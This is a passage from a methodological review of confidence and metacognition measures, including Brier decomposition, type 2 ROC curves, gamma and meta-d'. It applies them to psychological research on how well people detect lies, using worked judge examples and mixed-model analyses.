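Fleming and Lau describe a more extreme case. A person is right 60% of the time on a quiz, and rates every right answer 90% likely to be right and every wrong answer 80%. The uncertainty is 0.24, the calibration term is 0.262 and the resolution is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Yet someone who knew this person's habits could turn every 90% into 100% and every 80% into 0%, and get a perfect score. In Murphy's formula, resolution is the variance of the accuracy at each rating, which is already as high as it can be here. Fleming and Lau say that more varied ratings would improve the resolution further, because they loosely describe it as the variance of the ratings.

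When judges rate their confidence in their own verdicts, the event being forecast is "this verdict is right". The uncertainty term in the Brier score therefore depends on the judge's ability, whereas in weather forecasting it depends on the climate. It is 0.25 for a judge who is right half the time and 0.09 for one who is right 90% of the time. An able judge can therefore have a good Brier score even if his or her confidence ratings are uninformative.

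Researchers can also treat A's answers as forecasts that the statement is true. A confident "true" then means 90%, a hesitant "true" 60%, a hesitant "false" 40% and a confident "false" 10%. The Brier score is still 0.214, but it now splits into 0.250 + 0.009 − 0.045. The uncertainty term, 0.250, comes from the even mix of true and false statements. The resolution term, 0.045, is almost nine times as large as before because it includes A's ability to tell them apart. Since resolution depends on which event the judge is forecasting, a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing the event.

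### Calibration curves and overconfidence

A calibration curve plots the proportion of correct judgments against the stated probability of being correct. With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

Brier published an early table of this kind for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast probability was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when it was 80% or more, it rained only 50% of the time. The forecasts rose with the real chance of rain, but the high ones were much too high, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. He also warned that a good match between stated and observed probabilities does not make forecasts useful, because their usefulness depends on how often the forecaster can give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

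Judge A's curve has two points. At a stated 90% A is right 77% of the time, and at a stated 60% A is right 62.5% of the time. A's average stated confidence is 0.52 × 90% + 0.48 × 60% = 75.6%, compared with 70% right, so A is overconfident by 5.6 percentage points overall. A is overconfident by 13 points at the high level but underconfident by 2.5 points at the low one. The error at the high level is unlikely to be bad luck, because a judge who was really right 90% of the time would get 40 or fewer right in less than 1 in 200 sets of 52 judgments.

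Like A, many people are overconfident. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed calibration research in 1982, and Fleming and Lau cite them for the typical finding that people's stated probabilities are higher than the proportion of answers they get right. The size of this gap is hard to interpret as a trait of the person because it also depends on the questions. A judge who uses 90% and 60% in the same way on every test will look more overconfident when the questions are harder.

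An overall calibration curve can also conceal large errors in each kind of verdict. Suppose only 10% of statements are true and A treats each kind of statement as before. A's curve would not change, because A is equally accurate and equally confident with true and false statements. But of every 100 statements, A would give a confident "true" to 4 of the 10 true ones and 10.8 of the 90 false ones. Those verdicts would be right 27% of the time, although A's stated confidence is 90%. A's confident "false" verdicts would be right 97% of the time, and all the confident verdicts together would still be right 77% of the time. Anyone who uses a judge's confidence on a new mix of statements therefore needs separate curves for "true" and "false" verdicts, corrected for the new base rate.

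### Relabelling the ratings

A's miscalibration is easy to repair. If A keeps the same verdicts and ratings, but "high" now means 77% and "low" means 62.5%, the calibration term falls to zero on these data and the Brier score improves from 0.214 to 0.205. But A's ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones no better than before, because the same 12 errors still have the higher rating and the same 30 right verdicts still have the lower one.

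The forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert state that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle, but cannot improve resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. For example, a judge who is right 70% of the time and always says 70% is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution.

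Calibration still matters to someone who must act on a single verdict with no record of the judge's earlier ones, because they have to take the stated number at face value. A user with a long record can relabel the numbers to match the judge's past accuracy, and should care more about resolution.

The record has to be long, however. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the parts of the score, when computed from a sample, overstate what recalibration could achieve. The new labels of 77% and 62.5% come from the same 100 verdicts that produced the improved score of 0.205, so they reflect chance in that sample as well as A's real habits. Over 100 verdicts, a judge with A's accuracy and two meaningless confidence levels would have an average resolution of about 0.002 by chance alone, which is two-fifths of A's 0.005. Chance also inflates the calibration term,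 which would be about 0.003 even for a judge who was really right 90% and 60% of the time at the two levels. A fair test of relabelling would choose the new labels on one set of verdicts and compute the score on another.

### Confidence as a second detection task

The other tradition began in 1959, when Clarke and two of the founders of signal detection theory, Birdsall and Tanner, distinguished two types of ROC curve. In a type 1 task, the judge decides whether a statement is true or false, and in a type 2 task, the judge decides whether that verdict is right by giving a confidence rating. The signal in the type 2 task is a right verdict, and high confidence counts as a "yes" answer.

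Maniscalco and Lau set out the four outcomes. High confidence in a right verdict is a type 2 hit, and low confidence in a right verdict is a type 2 miss. High confidence in a wrong verdict is a type 2 false alarm, and low confidence in a wrong verdict is a type 2 correct rejection. The two rates are

type 2 hit rate = right verdicts with high confidence / all right verdicts

type 2 false-alarm rate = wrong verdicts with high confidence / all wrong verdicts

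A's type 2 hit rate is 40/70, or 0.57, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is 12/30, or 0.40. Changing the probabilities that "high" and "low" stand for leaves both rates unchanged. Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to report high confidence more often for correct judgments than for incorrect ones.

A confidence scale with more than two levels gives more than one pair of type 2 hit and false-alarm rates. On a scale from 1 to 4, a researcher can count only 4 as high confidence, then 3 and 4, then 2, 3 and 4, and each split gives one pair. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives the type 2 ROC curve. The area under it is the probability that the judge is more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A's two levels give a single point, and the area under the straight lines joining it to (0, 0) and (1,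 1) is 0.59. An area of 0.5 would mean that A's confidence carried no information about whether a verdict was right.

This area can be misleading for a biased judge. Judge B is right in 22 of 24 "false" verdicts but in only 48 of 76 "true" ones. Suppose B reports high confidence with every "false" and low confidence with every "true". B's type 2 hit rate is then 22/70, or 0.31, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is 2/30, or 0.07. The area is 0.62, better than A's, although B's confidence adds nothing to the verdicts. Researchers can avoid this by computing the type 2 rates separately for "true" and "false" verdicts. B would then show no sensitivity in either group, because B's confidence never varies within a group. A's type 2 hit and false-alarm rates are 0.57 and 0.40 in both groups.

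### Gamma and its faults

Memory researchers mostly preferred a simpler statistic. In 1984 Nelson recommended gamma, a measure of association that Goodman and Kruskal had published thirty years earlier, because it needs no assumption about normal distributions. To compute it, a researcher pairs every right verdict with every wrong one and discards the pairs with equal confidence. If C is the number of remaining pairs in which the right verdict has the higher rating, and D is the number in which the wrong verdict does,

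gamma = (C − D)/(C + D)

Gamma runs from −1 to 1. A has 40 × 18 = 720 favourable pairs and 30 × 12 = 360 unfavourable ones, so A's gamma is 0.33. The calculation ignores 1,020 of the 2,100 pairs because they are ties.

Gamma discards ties, and a judge who rarely reports high confidence has more of them, so gamma then depends on a small and unusual set of pairs. Fleming and Lau cite a 2009 simulation study in which Masson and Rotello showed that gamma changes with the general tendency to use high or low ratings. A researcher comparing cautious people with bold ones could therefore mistake a difference in rating style for a difference in self-knowledge.

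The signal detection model shows how large the effect can be. In the table below, an ideal judge has a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0, and reports high confidence whenever the impression of the statement is more than a certain distance from the criterion. Only that distance varies, and the judge's evidence stays the same. Phi is the ordinary correlation between confidence and accuracy, and type 2 d' is z(type 2 hit rate) − z(type 2 false-alarm rate).

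| Distance needed for high confidence | Type 2 hit rate | Type 2 false-alarm rate | Gamma | Phi | Type 2 d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 1.42 |
| 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 1.50 |

As the judge grows more cautious, gamma rises and phi falls, so two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from one set of ratings. The area under the full type 2 ROC curve is 0.80 in every row, because all four pairs of rates lie on the same curve. Measuring this area requires a confidence scale with enough levels to trace the curve. A scale with only "high" and "low" gives a single point, and if the researcher joins it to the corners with straight lines, the area is 0.70 in the top row, 0.73 in the second and 0.59 in the last.

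### Why a second normal model fails

Type 2 d' rises by a third in the last column of the table, although only the judge's caution changes. Several researchers used this measure, among them Kunimoto and colleagues in 2001. It applies the subtraction z(H) − z(F) to confidence ratings. The rationale is that if the subtraction removes the effect of the criterion from verdicts, it should also remove the effect of a judge's general leaning towards high or low confidence.

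Galvin and colleagues explained the failure in 2003. Type 2 d' assumes that the evidence behind right and wrong verdicts follows two normal distributions with equal variances. The model of the type 1 task rules this out, because its normal distributions for true and false statements, together with the criterion between them, already determine the distributions for right and wrong verdicts, and these have a different shape.

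The judge with a d' of 2 gives a "true" verdict whenever the impression is above the criterion of 0. Impressions of true statements have a mean of +1, so the right "true" verdicts come from a bell curve with its lower end cut off. Impressions of false statements have a mean of −1, so the wrong "true" verdicts come only from the upper tail of their curve, which is highest at the criterion and falls steadily from there. The distance from the criterion has a standard deviation of 0.79 for right verdicts and 0.45 for wrong ones. Fitting two bell curves of equal width to these distributions gives an answer that depends on where the judge draws the line for high confidence. In 2007 Evans and Azzopardi confirmed by simulation that the measure used by Kunimoto and colleagues changes with that line, and Maniscalco and Lau report that the normal model also fits real type 2 data poorly.

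Galvin and colleagues also considered what a judge should base confidence on. Confidence has to depend on the distance between the impression x and the criterion, or better still on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the impression given a right verdict divided by its probability given a wrong one. A judge who based confidence on x alone, reporting high confidence only when a statement seemed very true, would give low confidence to every "false" verdict, even those most likely to be right, and the type 2 ROC curve would typically fall below the chance line in places.

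Maniscalco and Lau avoid choosing one such rule. They place one confidence criterion on each side of the type 1 criterion and let the two move separately. With criteria at −1 and +1, a judge with a d' of 2 has a type 2 hit rate of 0.59 and a type 2 false-alarm rate of 0.14. With criteria at −1.5 and +0.76, the false-alarm rate is still 0.14, but the hit rate drops to 0.54. The evidence is the same, but the judge now demands more of it for a confident "false" than for a confident "true". Maniscalco and Lau leave open whether to call this a loss of sensitivity or only a change in criteria.

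### Harder questions make confidence look worse

The area under the type 2 ROC curve avoids the false assumption about normal distributions, but it too has a serious fault. Galvin and colleagues proved that it depends on the judge's d' and criterion in the type 1 task. For example, a judge who cannot tell true statements from false ones at all will be right half the time by luck, and could not identify the lucky guesses even with perfect self-knowledge.

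The same thing happens gradually when d' is above zero. Here are two ideal judges, both with a criterion of 0 and confidence criteria at −1 and +1. They differ only in d', as one person's d' might differ between an easy test and a hard one.

| | d' = 2 | d' = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 84% | 69% |
| Right when confidence is high | 96% | 82% |
| Right when confidence is low | 72% | 61% |
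| Type 2 hit rate | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Type 2 false-alarm rate | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gamma | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Area under the full type 2 ROC curve | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Both judges use all their evidence when they rate their confidence, yet every measure of metacognitive sensitivity in the table is worse for the judge with the harder test. Their calibration also differs. If "high" means 90% and "low" means 60% for both, the judge with the easy test is 76% confident on average and right 84% of the time, while the other is 71% confident and right 69% of the time. The same use of the scale therefore looks underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

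Murphy's resolution has the same weakness, and dividing it by the uncertainty doesn't correct for difficulty. The result is the share of the variance in being right or wrong that confidence accounts for, which is 11% for the judge with a d' of 2 and 5% for the judge with a d' of 1. With only two confidence levels, this share equals phi squared.

This complicates claims that less able people are also worse at judging their own performance. In 1999 Kruger and Dunning reported that the people who scored lowest on a range of tests had the largest gap between their results and their self-ratings. Fleming and Lau object that one overall rating per person cannot separate a habit of rating oneself highly from an inability to tell one's good answers from bad ones. Poor performers should also give less informative ratings even if they use their evidence perfectly, because they have less of it.

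Researchers can get around the problem by making the type 1 task equally hard for everyone before comparing confidence. In vision experiments, they can adjust the brightness or contrast of an image until each person is right equally often. Nobody has a comparable control for the difficulty of a factual claim or the skill of a liar.

Statements also vary in difficulty within a test, which distorts the measures in the other direction. Suppose a judge has a d' of 2 on half the statements and 1 on the other half, and reports high confidence on all the easy ones and low confidence on all the hard ones. The type 2 rates are 0.55 and 0.34, further apart than A's, although this judge cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones within either half. The gap comes from recognising which statements are hard, a useful skill but a different one from recognising one's own mistakes.

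A's rates of 0.57 and 0.40 are close together partly because A's d' is only 1.05, and perhaps also because A uses the evidence poorly when rating confidence. To separate the two causes, a researcher has to compare A with an ideal judge who has the same d', which is the idea behind meta-d'.

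## 1980s to 2024: What experiments on lie detection found

The average judge has a d' of about 0.2 when deciding whether strangers are lying, so Judge A, with a d' of 1.05, would be an exceptional lie detector. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about why the average is so low and whether police officers do any better. Some of these disagreements turned out to be more about how to measure lie detection than about how well people do it.

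### The standard experiment

In the usual design, a researcher asks volunteers, called senders, to tell the truth or lie about their attitudes or about something they saw or did. The researcher films them and shows the clips to judges, who answer "truth" or "lie" to each one. The judges don't know the senders and have no polygraph or other aid.

*Accuracy of deception judgments*, the 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, describes a typical study. About 41 judges each see 16 clips of 52 seconds, all from different senders. Only about one in eight groups of judges had a special incentive to be right.

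Earlier reviews seemed to disagree about how well people detect lies. In 1980 Kraut averaged ten experiments and found that judges were right 57% of the time, and in 2000 Vrij found almost the same figure in 39 later studies. But reviews published in 1980 and 1981 covered experiments in which judges rated honesty on a scale instead of choosing between two answers. They found that ratings of truths and lies differed by 0.86 and 1.14 standard deviations, which would be a strong effect by the standards of social psychology. Perhaps people could detect lies better than their two-way choices showed.

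Bond and DePaulo collected 206 documents, 73 of them unpublished, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 senders. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements and caught 47% of the lies. The apparent advantage of rating scales disappeared in this larger collection, where the average difference between ratings of truths and lies fell to about 0.35 standard deviations. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across groups of judges, but fewer than one in seven groups exceeded 60%. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the standard deviation in accuracy between studies was only 4.5 percentage points.

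### From 54% to d'

The unrounded rates are 61.34% for truths and 47.55% for lies, so the hit rate is 0.613 and the false-alarm rate is 0.525. The usual formulas then give

d' = z(0.613) − z(0.525) = 0.288 − 0.061 = 0.23

c = −0.5(0.288 + 0.061) = −0.17

These values come from the pooled rates, not from averaging the d' of individual judges. Pooling judges with different criteria lowers d', so the average judge's d' is probably a little higher than 0.23. The rounded rates of 61% and 47% give a d' of 0.20.

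The negative c is the truth bias, and it barely lowers these judges' accuracy. With the same d' and a criterion of 0, they would be right 54.5% of the time instead of 54.4%. Their impressions of true and false statements overlap so much that no criterion would noticeably improve accuracy when half the statements are lies. Telling people to be less trusting would make them believe fewer lies but disbelieve more true statements, leaving them with about the same number of mistakes.

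In studies where judges caught more lies, they also rejected more truths, and accuracy on lies correlated at −0.53 with accuracy on truths. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were. On an ROC plot, the studies would be scattered along one low curve.

A d' this small is very hard to measure in one person. With 16 statements, the standard error for an average judge is about 0.63, nearly three times the d' of 0.23. That judge would need about 480 statements for the d' to differ significantly from zero.

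### Why d is not d'

Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, objects to how researchers usually judge the 54% result. The difference from chance in the meta-analysis is very reliable, with a t statistic of nearly 40 and an effect size of d = 0.41. Yet researchers who promote other ways of detecting lies tend to describe 54% as hardly better than guessing, then present their own method's effect as impressive because it is statistically significant. Levine calls this use of metrics a "shell game". On a common scale, many of the alternatives do no better. The reanalysis in *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* likewise describes human lie detection as poor in absolute terms but substantially better than chance.

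The d of 0.41 is in different units from d', so it is not equivalent to a d' of 0.41. To compute d, Bond and DePaulo subtracted the percentage of lies that judges believed from the percentage of truths they believed, then divided by a standard deviation, preferably that of the judges' scores. The unit of d' is the spread of one judge's impressions from statement to statement.

This makes d depend on the length of the test. Judges who see more statements have less noisy scores, so the standard deviation shrinks and d grows. Suppose every judge has exactly the pooled hit and false-alarm rates, and the scores differ only by chance:

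| Statements of each kind per judge | d' | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 1.02 |

A researcher could report a small, medium or large d for the same people by changing the number of clips. Bond and DePaulo noted that their d would rank above the 60th percentile among 474 effects in social psychology. This ranking is a fair reply to anyone who calls the effect nonexistent, but a court can't use it to decide how far to trust a juror's impression of a witness. The percentages and d' are more useful for that.

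Levine also says the 54% applies only when judges watch a stranger's behaviour in real time, half the statements are lies, and the judges cannot use evidence, motives or what they know about the subject. He counts more than two dozen experiments since 2006 in which people did much better by other methods, and he recommends fact-checking and critical thinking over watching for signs of lying. The low d' of judges who watch a face is therefore a poor predictor of how well judges do when they can check a quotation or a calculation.

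### Police training and investigator bias

In 2002 Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin used signal detection theory to examine how training and experience, such as police officers have, affect lie detection. Both shifted the criterion but not d'. Trained and experienced people were more likely to answer "lie", but they separated lies from truths no better than anyone else. Meissner and Kassin called this tendency to answer "lie" investigator bias.

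Such a shift can be mistaken for skill. The example below compares an ordinary judge with a hypothetical investigator. Both have the d' of 0.23 from the pooled rates, but the ordinary judge leans towards "truth" and the investigator leans equally far towards "lie".

| | Ordinary judge (c = −0.17) | Investigator (c = +0.17) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest statements believed | 61% | 48% |
| Lies caught | 48% | 61% |
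| Percent correct when half the statements are lies | 54% | 54% |
| Percent correct when one in five is a lie | 59% | 50% |

If a training course tested its graduates only on lies, it could advertise an improvement of about 14 percentage points, even though the graduates would also disbelieve 14 more honest people in every hundred. A detective who is only choosing whom to question again may reasonably accept those extra errors. But the course would only have made its graduates more suspicious, which an instructor could have done by telling them to trust people less.

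Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, also report that people who assess credibility in their work do no better than others. Bond and DePaulo's collection included 2,842 such people, so this conclusion rests on a large sample. But most of the evidence comes from clips shown in a laboratory, where an officer can't ask a follow-up question or compare a story with the evidence.

### Bad judges or weak evidence?

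Judges may have a low d' because they rely on the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes, and miss better ones, or because liars and honest people behave so similarly that good signs hardly exist. Teaching judges the right signs helps only in the first case.

Surveys suggested that judges rely on the wrong cues. When people were asked how to spot a liar, the most common answer in 51 of 58 countries was avoiding eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying. But people may not know how they reach their verdicts, so Hartwig and Bond looked at which behaviours went with a verdict of "lie" instead of relying on what judges said about their methods.

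They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. For each cue, a researcher computes one correlation with actual lying and another with the judges' verdicts. The number of details in a statement, for example, correlates at −0.20 with lying and −0.37 with judgments of lying. Liars give fewer details, and judges correctly treat a lack of detail as suspicious.

A regression on many cues then shows how well they predict lying, how well they predict verdicts, and how closely the two sets of predictions match. Leaving aside any knowledge that the measured cues fail to capture,

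accuracy = (predictability of lying) × (match) × (predictability of verdicts)

where all four quantities are correlations. Take invented values of 0.5 for both kinds of predictability. If judges use the cues in exactly the right proportions, the match is 1 and accuracy is 0.25. If they use them badly and the match is 0.5, accuracy falls to 0.125. But even a perfect match can't raise accuracy above the 0.5 that the cues allow.

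Hartwig and Bond found a very strong match between the cues judges relied on and the cues that accompany lying. Across 153 samples, verdicts of "lie" correlated most strongly with the speaker seeming incompetent (r = 0.59) and ambivalent (r = 0.49). Eye contact, a widely cited cue, correlated with those verdicts at only −0.15. Judges' intuitions were more accurate than their explanations of them, and the main limit on accuracy was the weakness of the cues. Hartwig and Bond concluded that making liars behave more differently from honest people would help more than teaching judges what to look for.

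The correlation for details illustrates how weak the cues are. With equal numbers of truths and lies, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a distance of 2 × 0.20/√(1 − 0.20²), or 0.41 standard deviations, between them. Someone who counted details perfectly and used no other cue would have a d' of 0.41 and be right 58% of the time. This is still far below A, but it is better than the average judge, so people miss some of the available information, perhaps because nobody can count details reliably while watching a clip once.

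Even with a strong average match, some cue might work well for a particular person or situation but disappear when researchers average over many of them. Levine accepts that cues vary but doubts that this variation helps a judge, who can't know in advance which cue will work for the next statement. It might help someone who knows the sender well, but Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judge and sender already knew each other.

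On this evidence, d' depends on the statements as well as the judge. A judge with a d' of 0.2 on one set may have a d' of 1 on another. Two judges' values are comparable only if they judged the same statements or equally difficult ones.

### Does confidence help?

DePaulo and colleagues reviewed the research in 1997 and found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy was close to zero. Smith and Leach argued in 2019 that the field had used the wrong measures, and showed that people's high-confidence judgments are more accurate than their low-confidence ones.

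Both findings can be true. A correlation across judges uses one average confidence rating and one accuracy score per person, so it shows whether confident people are better lie detectors, but not whether a given person is more accurate when more confident. And if judges barely differ in ability, their accuracy scores on a short test differ mostly by luck, which nothing about the judges could predict.

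A low d' also limits the correlation between confidence and accuracy within one judge. An ideal judge with a d' of 0.23 and a criterion of 0 might report high confidence whenever the impression is more than one standard deviation from the criterion. The high-confidence verdicts would be right 59% of the time and the others 53%, so the correlation would be only 0.06. A study would need about 1,200 verdicts for a difference of that size to reach significance. A typical study, with 41 judges and 16 clips, has about 650.

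A near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that people lack insight into the accuracy of their verdicts. Smith and Leach's result suggests that they have some insight, but at this d' even an ideal judge's confident verdicts would be wrong two times in five.

The size of the correlation between confidence and accuracy could also help show why accuracy is above 50%. Levine has argued that a few liars are transparent and that judges can barely detect the rest. Suppose that 18% of liars give themselves away to every judge, and judges guess about everyone else. Overall accuracy would again be 54.5%. But a judge who was confident only about the transparent liars would always be right when confident, and the correlation would be 0.29 instead of 0.06. Confidence ratings might therefore show whether a few lies are obvious or all lies give off a faint signal, which percent correct alone can't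 show.

DePaulo and colleagues also found that judges were more confident when judging truths than when judging lies. They thought such indirect measures held great promise, since people who couldn't tell lies from truths in their verdicts might still show some discrimination in their confidence. Levine gives the effect size as d = 0.30 and points out that this is smaller than the roughly 0.40 for ordinary verdicts. Signal detection theory also predicts a small difference in confidence without any hidden knowledge. A judge with the pooled d' of 0.23 and the pooled truth bias, using the same rule for confidence, would report high confidence for 34% of truths and 32% of lies, because truths tend to fall further from a criterion that already favours them.

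Claims about unconscious lie detection have also been challenged. In 2014 ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney reported two experiments in which indirect measures beat direct verdicts. Levine notes that the indirect effects, 0.32 and 0.27, were below the usual figure for direct verdicts. He attributes their advantage to unusually poor direct judgments in those experiments, at −0.23 and −0.01. He doesn't rule out an unconscious advantage under some conditions, but later attempts to replicate such effects have given mixed results.

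No lie-detection study appears to have computed meta-d'. The low d' would also make the ratio of meta-d' to d' difficult to estimate, because the denominator would be close to zero and small errors in d' would change the ratio greatly.

### Some people look honest whatever they say

In 2008 Bond and DePaulo examined differences between individuals rather than average accuracy. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best individual score in the studies they examined was about 75%, no higher than the best score expected if that many people had guessed. Judges differed little in accuracy, but senders varied greatly in how credible they seemed, and some looked honest whether or not they were lying.

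This creates a problem for the usual analysis, which computes d' for each judge and then averages over judges. Suppose an experiment has only two senders. Judges believe Ann 80% of the time and Ben 40% of the time, regardless of what either says. If Ann happens to tell the truth and Ben to lie, the hit rate is 0.80, the false-alarm rate is 0.40 and d' is 1.1, slightly better than Judge A's. If they swap roles, d' is −1.1, although the judges can't detect lies in either case.

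Adding judges won't reveal the mistake, because it comes from having only two senders and every judge shares it. With 1,000 judges, the conventional standard error would be about 0.06, so a d' of 1.1 would look beyond doubt. Ordinary experiments reduce the problem by using more senders, but a typical one still has only 16.

### A mixed model for judges and senders

Matti Vuorre and Mircea Zloteanu propose a remedy in a 2024 journal tutorial. In the accompanying computational notebook, they replace the separate calculation for each judge with one regression on all the individual verdicts. The regression simultaneously estimates how judges differ and how clips differ. Statisticians call these two sets of effects crossed, because each judge sees many clips and many judges see each clip.

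Let t be +½ for a true statement and −½ for a false one. For judge j and statement i, the model is

P(judge j answers "true" to statement i) = Φ(−c + d't + u_j + v_j t + w_i)

Here c and d' describe the average judge, and the other terms are departures from the average:

- u_j is judge j's extra readiness to answer "true", so that judge's own criterion is c − u_j.
- v_j is the difference between judge j's d' and the average.
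- w_i is how much more believable statement i seems than an average statement of its kind.

In the model, each kind of departure follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation estimated from the data. u_j and v_j can be correlated, since suspicious judges may be better or worse at the task than others.

Without the last three terms, the equation gives Φ(d'/2 − c) for a true statement and Φ(−d'/2 − c) for a false one, which are the hit and false-alarm rates of the standard model. The regression's intercept is −c and its slope is d'. Statisticians call a regression that uses Φ this way a probit model. If t were coded as 1 and 0 instead of +½ and −½, the intercept would describe only the false statements.

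Vuorre and Zloteanu code the answer "lie" as 1, so their intercept has the opposite sign. Their model formula in the R package brms is: `sayLie ~ 1 + isLie + (1 + isLie | Participant) + (1 | Stimulus)`. The terms `1 + isLie` before the brackets represent the average criterion and d', and the bracketed terms represent variation between judges and between clips.

The notebook fits the model to the synthetic data on 106 judges discussed earlier, with and without the clip effects. Here are the results, with the sign of c reversed so that a negative value again means a leaning towards "true":

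| | Without clip effects | With clip effects |
|---|---|---|
| d' (95% interval) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.10) | 0.00 (−0.37 to 0.36) |
| c (95% interval) | −0.24 (−0.28 to −0.20) | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.05) |

Including the clip effects hardly changes the estimates, but it makes the interval for d' about four times as wide. An analyst who used the simpler model could claim to have shown that these judges have almost no ability. Under the fuller model, the data are also compatible with a d' of 0.3, higher than the pooled figure from the meta-analysis.

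The reason is that clips in these data vary much more in believability than judges vary in their general readiness to answer "lie". The standard deviation is 0.58 for clips and 0.13 for judges. An average judge believes an average clip about 60% of the time, a clip one standard deviation more believable 80% of the time, and a clip one standard deviation less believable 37% of the time. A judge one standard deviation more trusting than average believes an average clip only 65% of the time.

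Nearly all the uncertainty in d' comes from the clips. The average w for 20 true clips has a standard error of 0.58/√20, as does the average for 20 false ones, so their difference has a standard error of 0.58 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.18. The model's standard error for d' is 0.19, and adding any number of judges would barely reduce it. Reducing the part that comes from clips to 0.05 would take about 270 clips of each kind.

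If clips in other experiments vary as much as these, the choice of clips alone would give a typical study with eight truths and eight lies a standard error of 0.29 in d'. That is larger than the average judge's d'. It is also roughly enough to produce the real differences between studies in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, which have a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, or about 0.23 in d'. Some findings that one type of lie is easier to detect than another may therefore reflect a few senders rather than the type of lie.

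### What the mixed model changes for Judge A

A's standard error of 0.26 stays the same because A saw each statement once, so the variation between statements is already part of the noise in A's answers. The error of a group average does change. If 100 judges with A's hit and false-alarm rates saw the same 100 statements, the usual calculation would give their average d' a standard error of 0.026. But with a spread of 0.58 between statements, the choice of statements would leave an error of about 0.12, however many judges took part. Assertions from a single debate can also share an error of this kind.

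The model also changes A's estimated ability, because it uses the other judges as evidence about A. An approximate formula is

estimate = group average + k × (A's own d' − group average)

k = (spread of ability)² / [(spread of ability)² + (A's standard error)²]

In the example data, the judges' d' has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.34. In such a group, k would be about 0.62 for A, and the estimate of A's d' would fall from 1.05 to 0.66. If A had earned the same rates on only 40 statements, the estimate would fall to 0.42. This adjustment, called shrinkage, is sensible when most high scores in a group are due to luck. It underrates a judge who really is exceptional, and the only way to correct that is to have the judge assess more statements. Shrinkage also removes the need to add half a hit to a perfect record, because the rest of the group's data keep the estimate finite.

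Averaging over statements also lowers the measured d'. If the model's d' is the same for every statement but believability varies with standard deviation s, the d' computed from pooled answers equals the model's d' divided by √(1 + s²). For s = 0.58, this lowers d' by about 14%, so a true value of 1 would appear as 0.87. Applying the same correction to the meta-analysis's 0.23 would raise it to 0.26, which is still very low.

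### Comparing groups, and the model's limits

Vuorre and Zloteanu extend the model to three groups of judges, who had training in recognising emotions, bogus training or no training. Compared with no training, d' was 0.30 higher with bogus training, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.56, and 0.29 higher with emotion training. It was 0.01 lower with emotion training than with bogus training, with an interval for the difference from −0.25 to 0.22. The data are synthetic, so they can't show that either kind of training works, but they illustrate why a control group should get some sort of training. If the only comparison were with no training, the emotion course would look effective.

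The intervals for these differences are narrower than the interval for any one group's d' because all three groups saw the same clips. An unusually convincing liar affected every group equally, so that effect cancels out of the comparison. But the model assumes that training has the same effect on every clip. If emotion training helped only with a few expressive senders, the interval would be too narrow when applied to new clips. The model could include a term that lets the training effect vary between clips, though 40 clips are too few to estimate it well.

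The notebook's last model compares two sets of clips, labelled affective and experiential. For people without training, d' was 0.68 higher on the experiential clips, a difference three times the pooled d' from the meta-analysis. But the interval for this difference was wide, from −0.16 to 1.53, because each set contained only ten lies and ten truths.

The clip effect also combines two things. A clip may seem honest because its sender always seems honest or because that particular statement was convincing, and no analysis can separate the two if each sender appears only once. An experiment in which every sender both lies and tells the truth can estimate how honest each person generally seems and how much that person's credibility drops when lying. With enough statements from each sender, the second estimate would show whether most liars are slightly detectable or a few are almost completely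 so.

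## 2012 to 2017: How meta-d' is defined and estimated

Galvin and colleagues had shown that a judge's d' and criterion limit how informative the judge's confidence can be. Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, used that limit to define a measure. For any d' and criterion c, the signal detection model gives the type 2 ROC curve of an ideal judge, meaning one who bases confidence on the same impression as the verdict, with no loss of information. A researcher can also start from a real judge's curve and look for the d' at which an ideal judge would have produced it. Maniscalco and Lau named this value meta-d'.

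Meta-d' is in the same units as d', so the two are directly comparable. Judge A's verdicts have a d' of 1.05, but A's confidence ratings are only about as informative as those of an ideal judge with a d' of 0.72. Some of the evidence behind A's verdicts seems to be missing from the ratings. Maniscalco and Lau first applied the measure to a visual task in which people chose between two intervals, and found that meta-d' was close to d' but significantly below it.

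### Confidence criteria on both sides of c

A judge who reports only high or low confidence needs two criteria besides c: c_T, which lies above c, and c_F, which lies below it. The judge gives a confident "true" when the impression is above c_T and a confident "false" when it is below c_F. For impressions between c_F and c_T, the judge reports low confidence.

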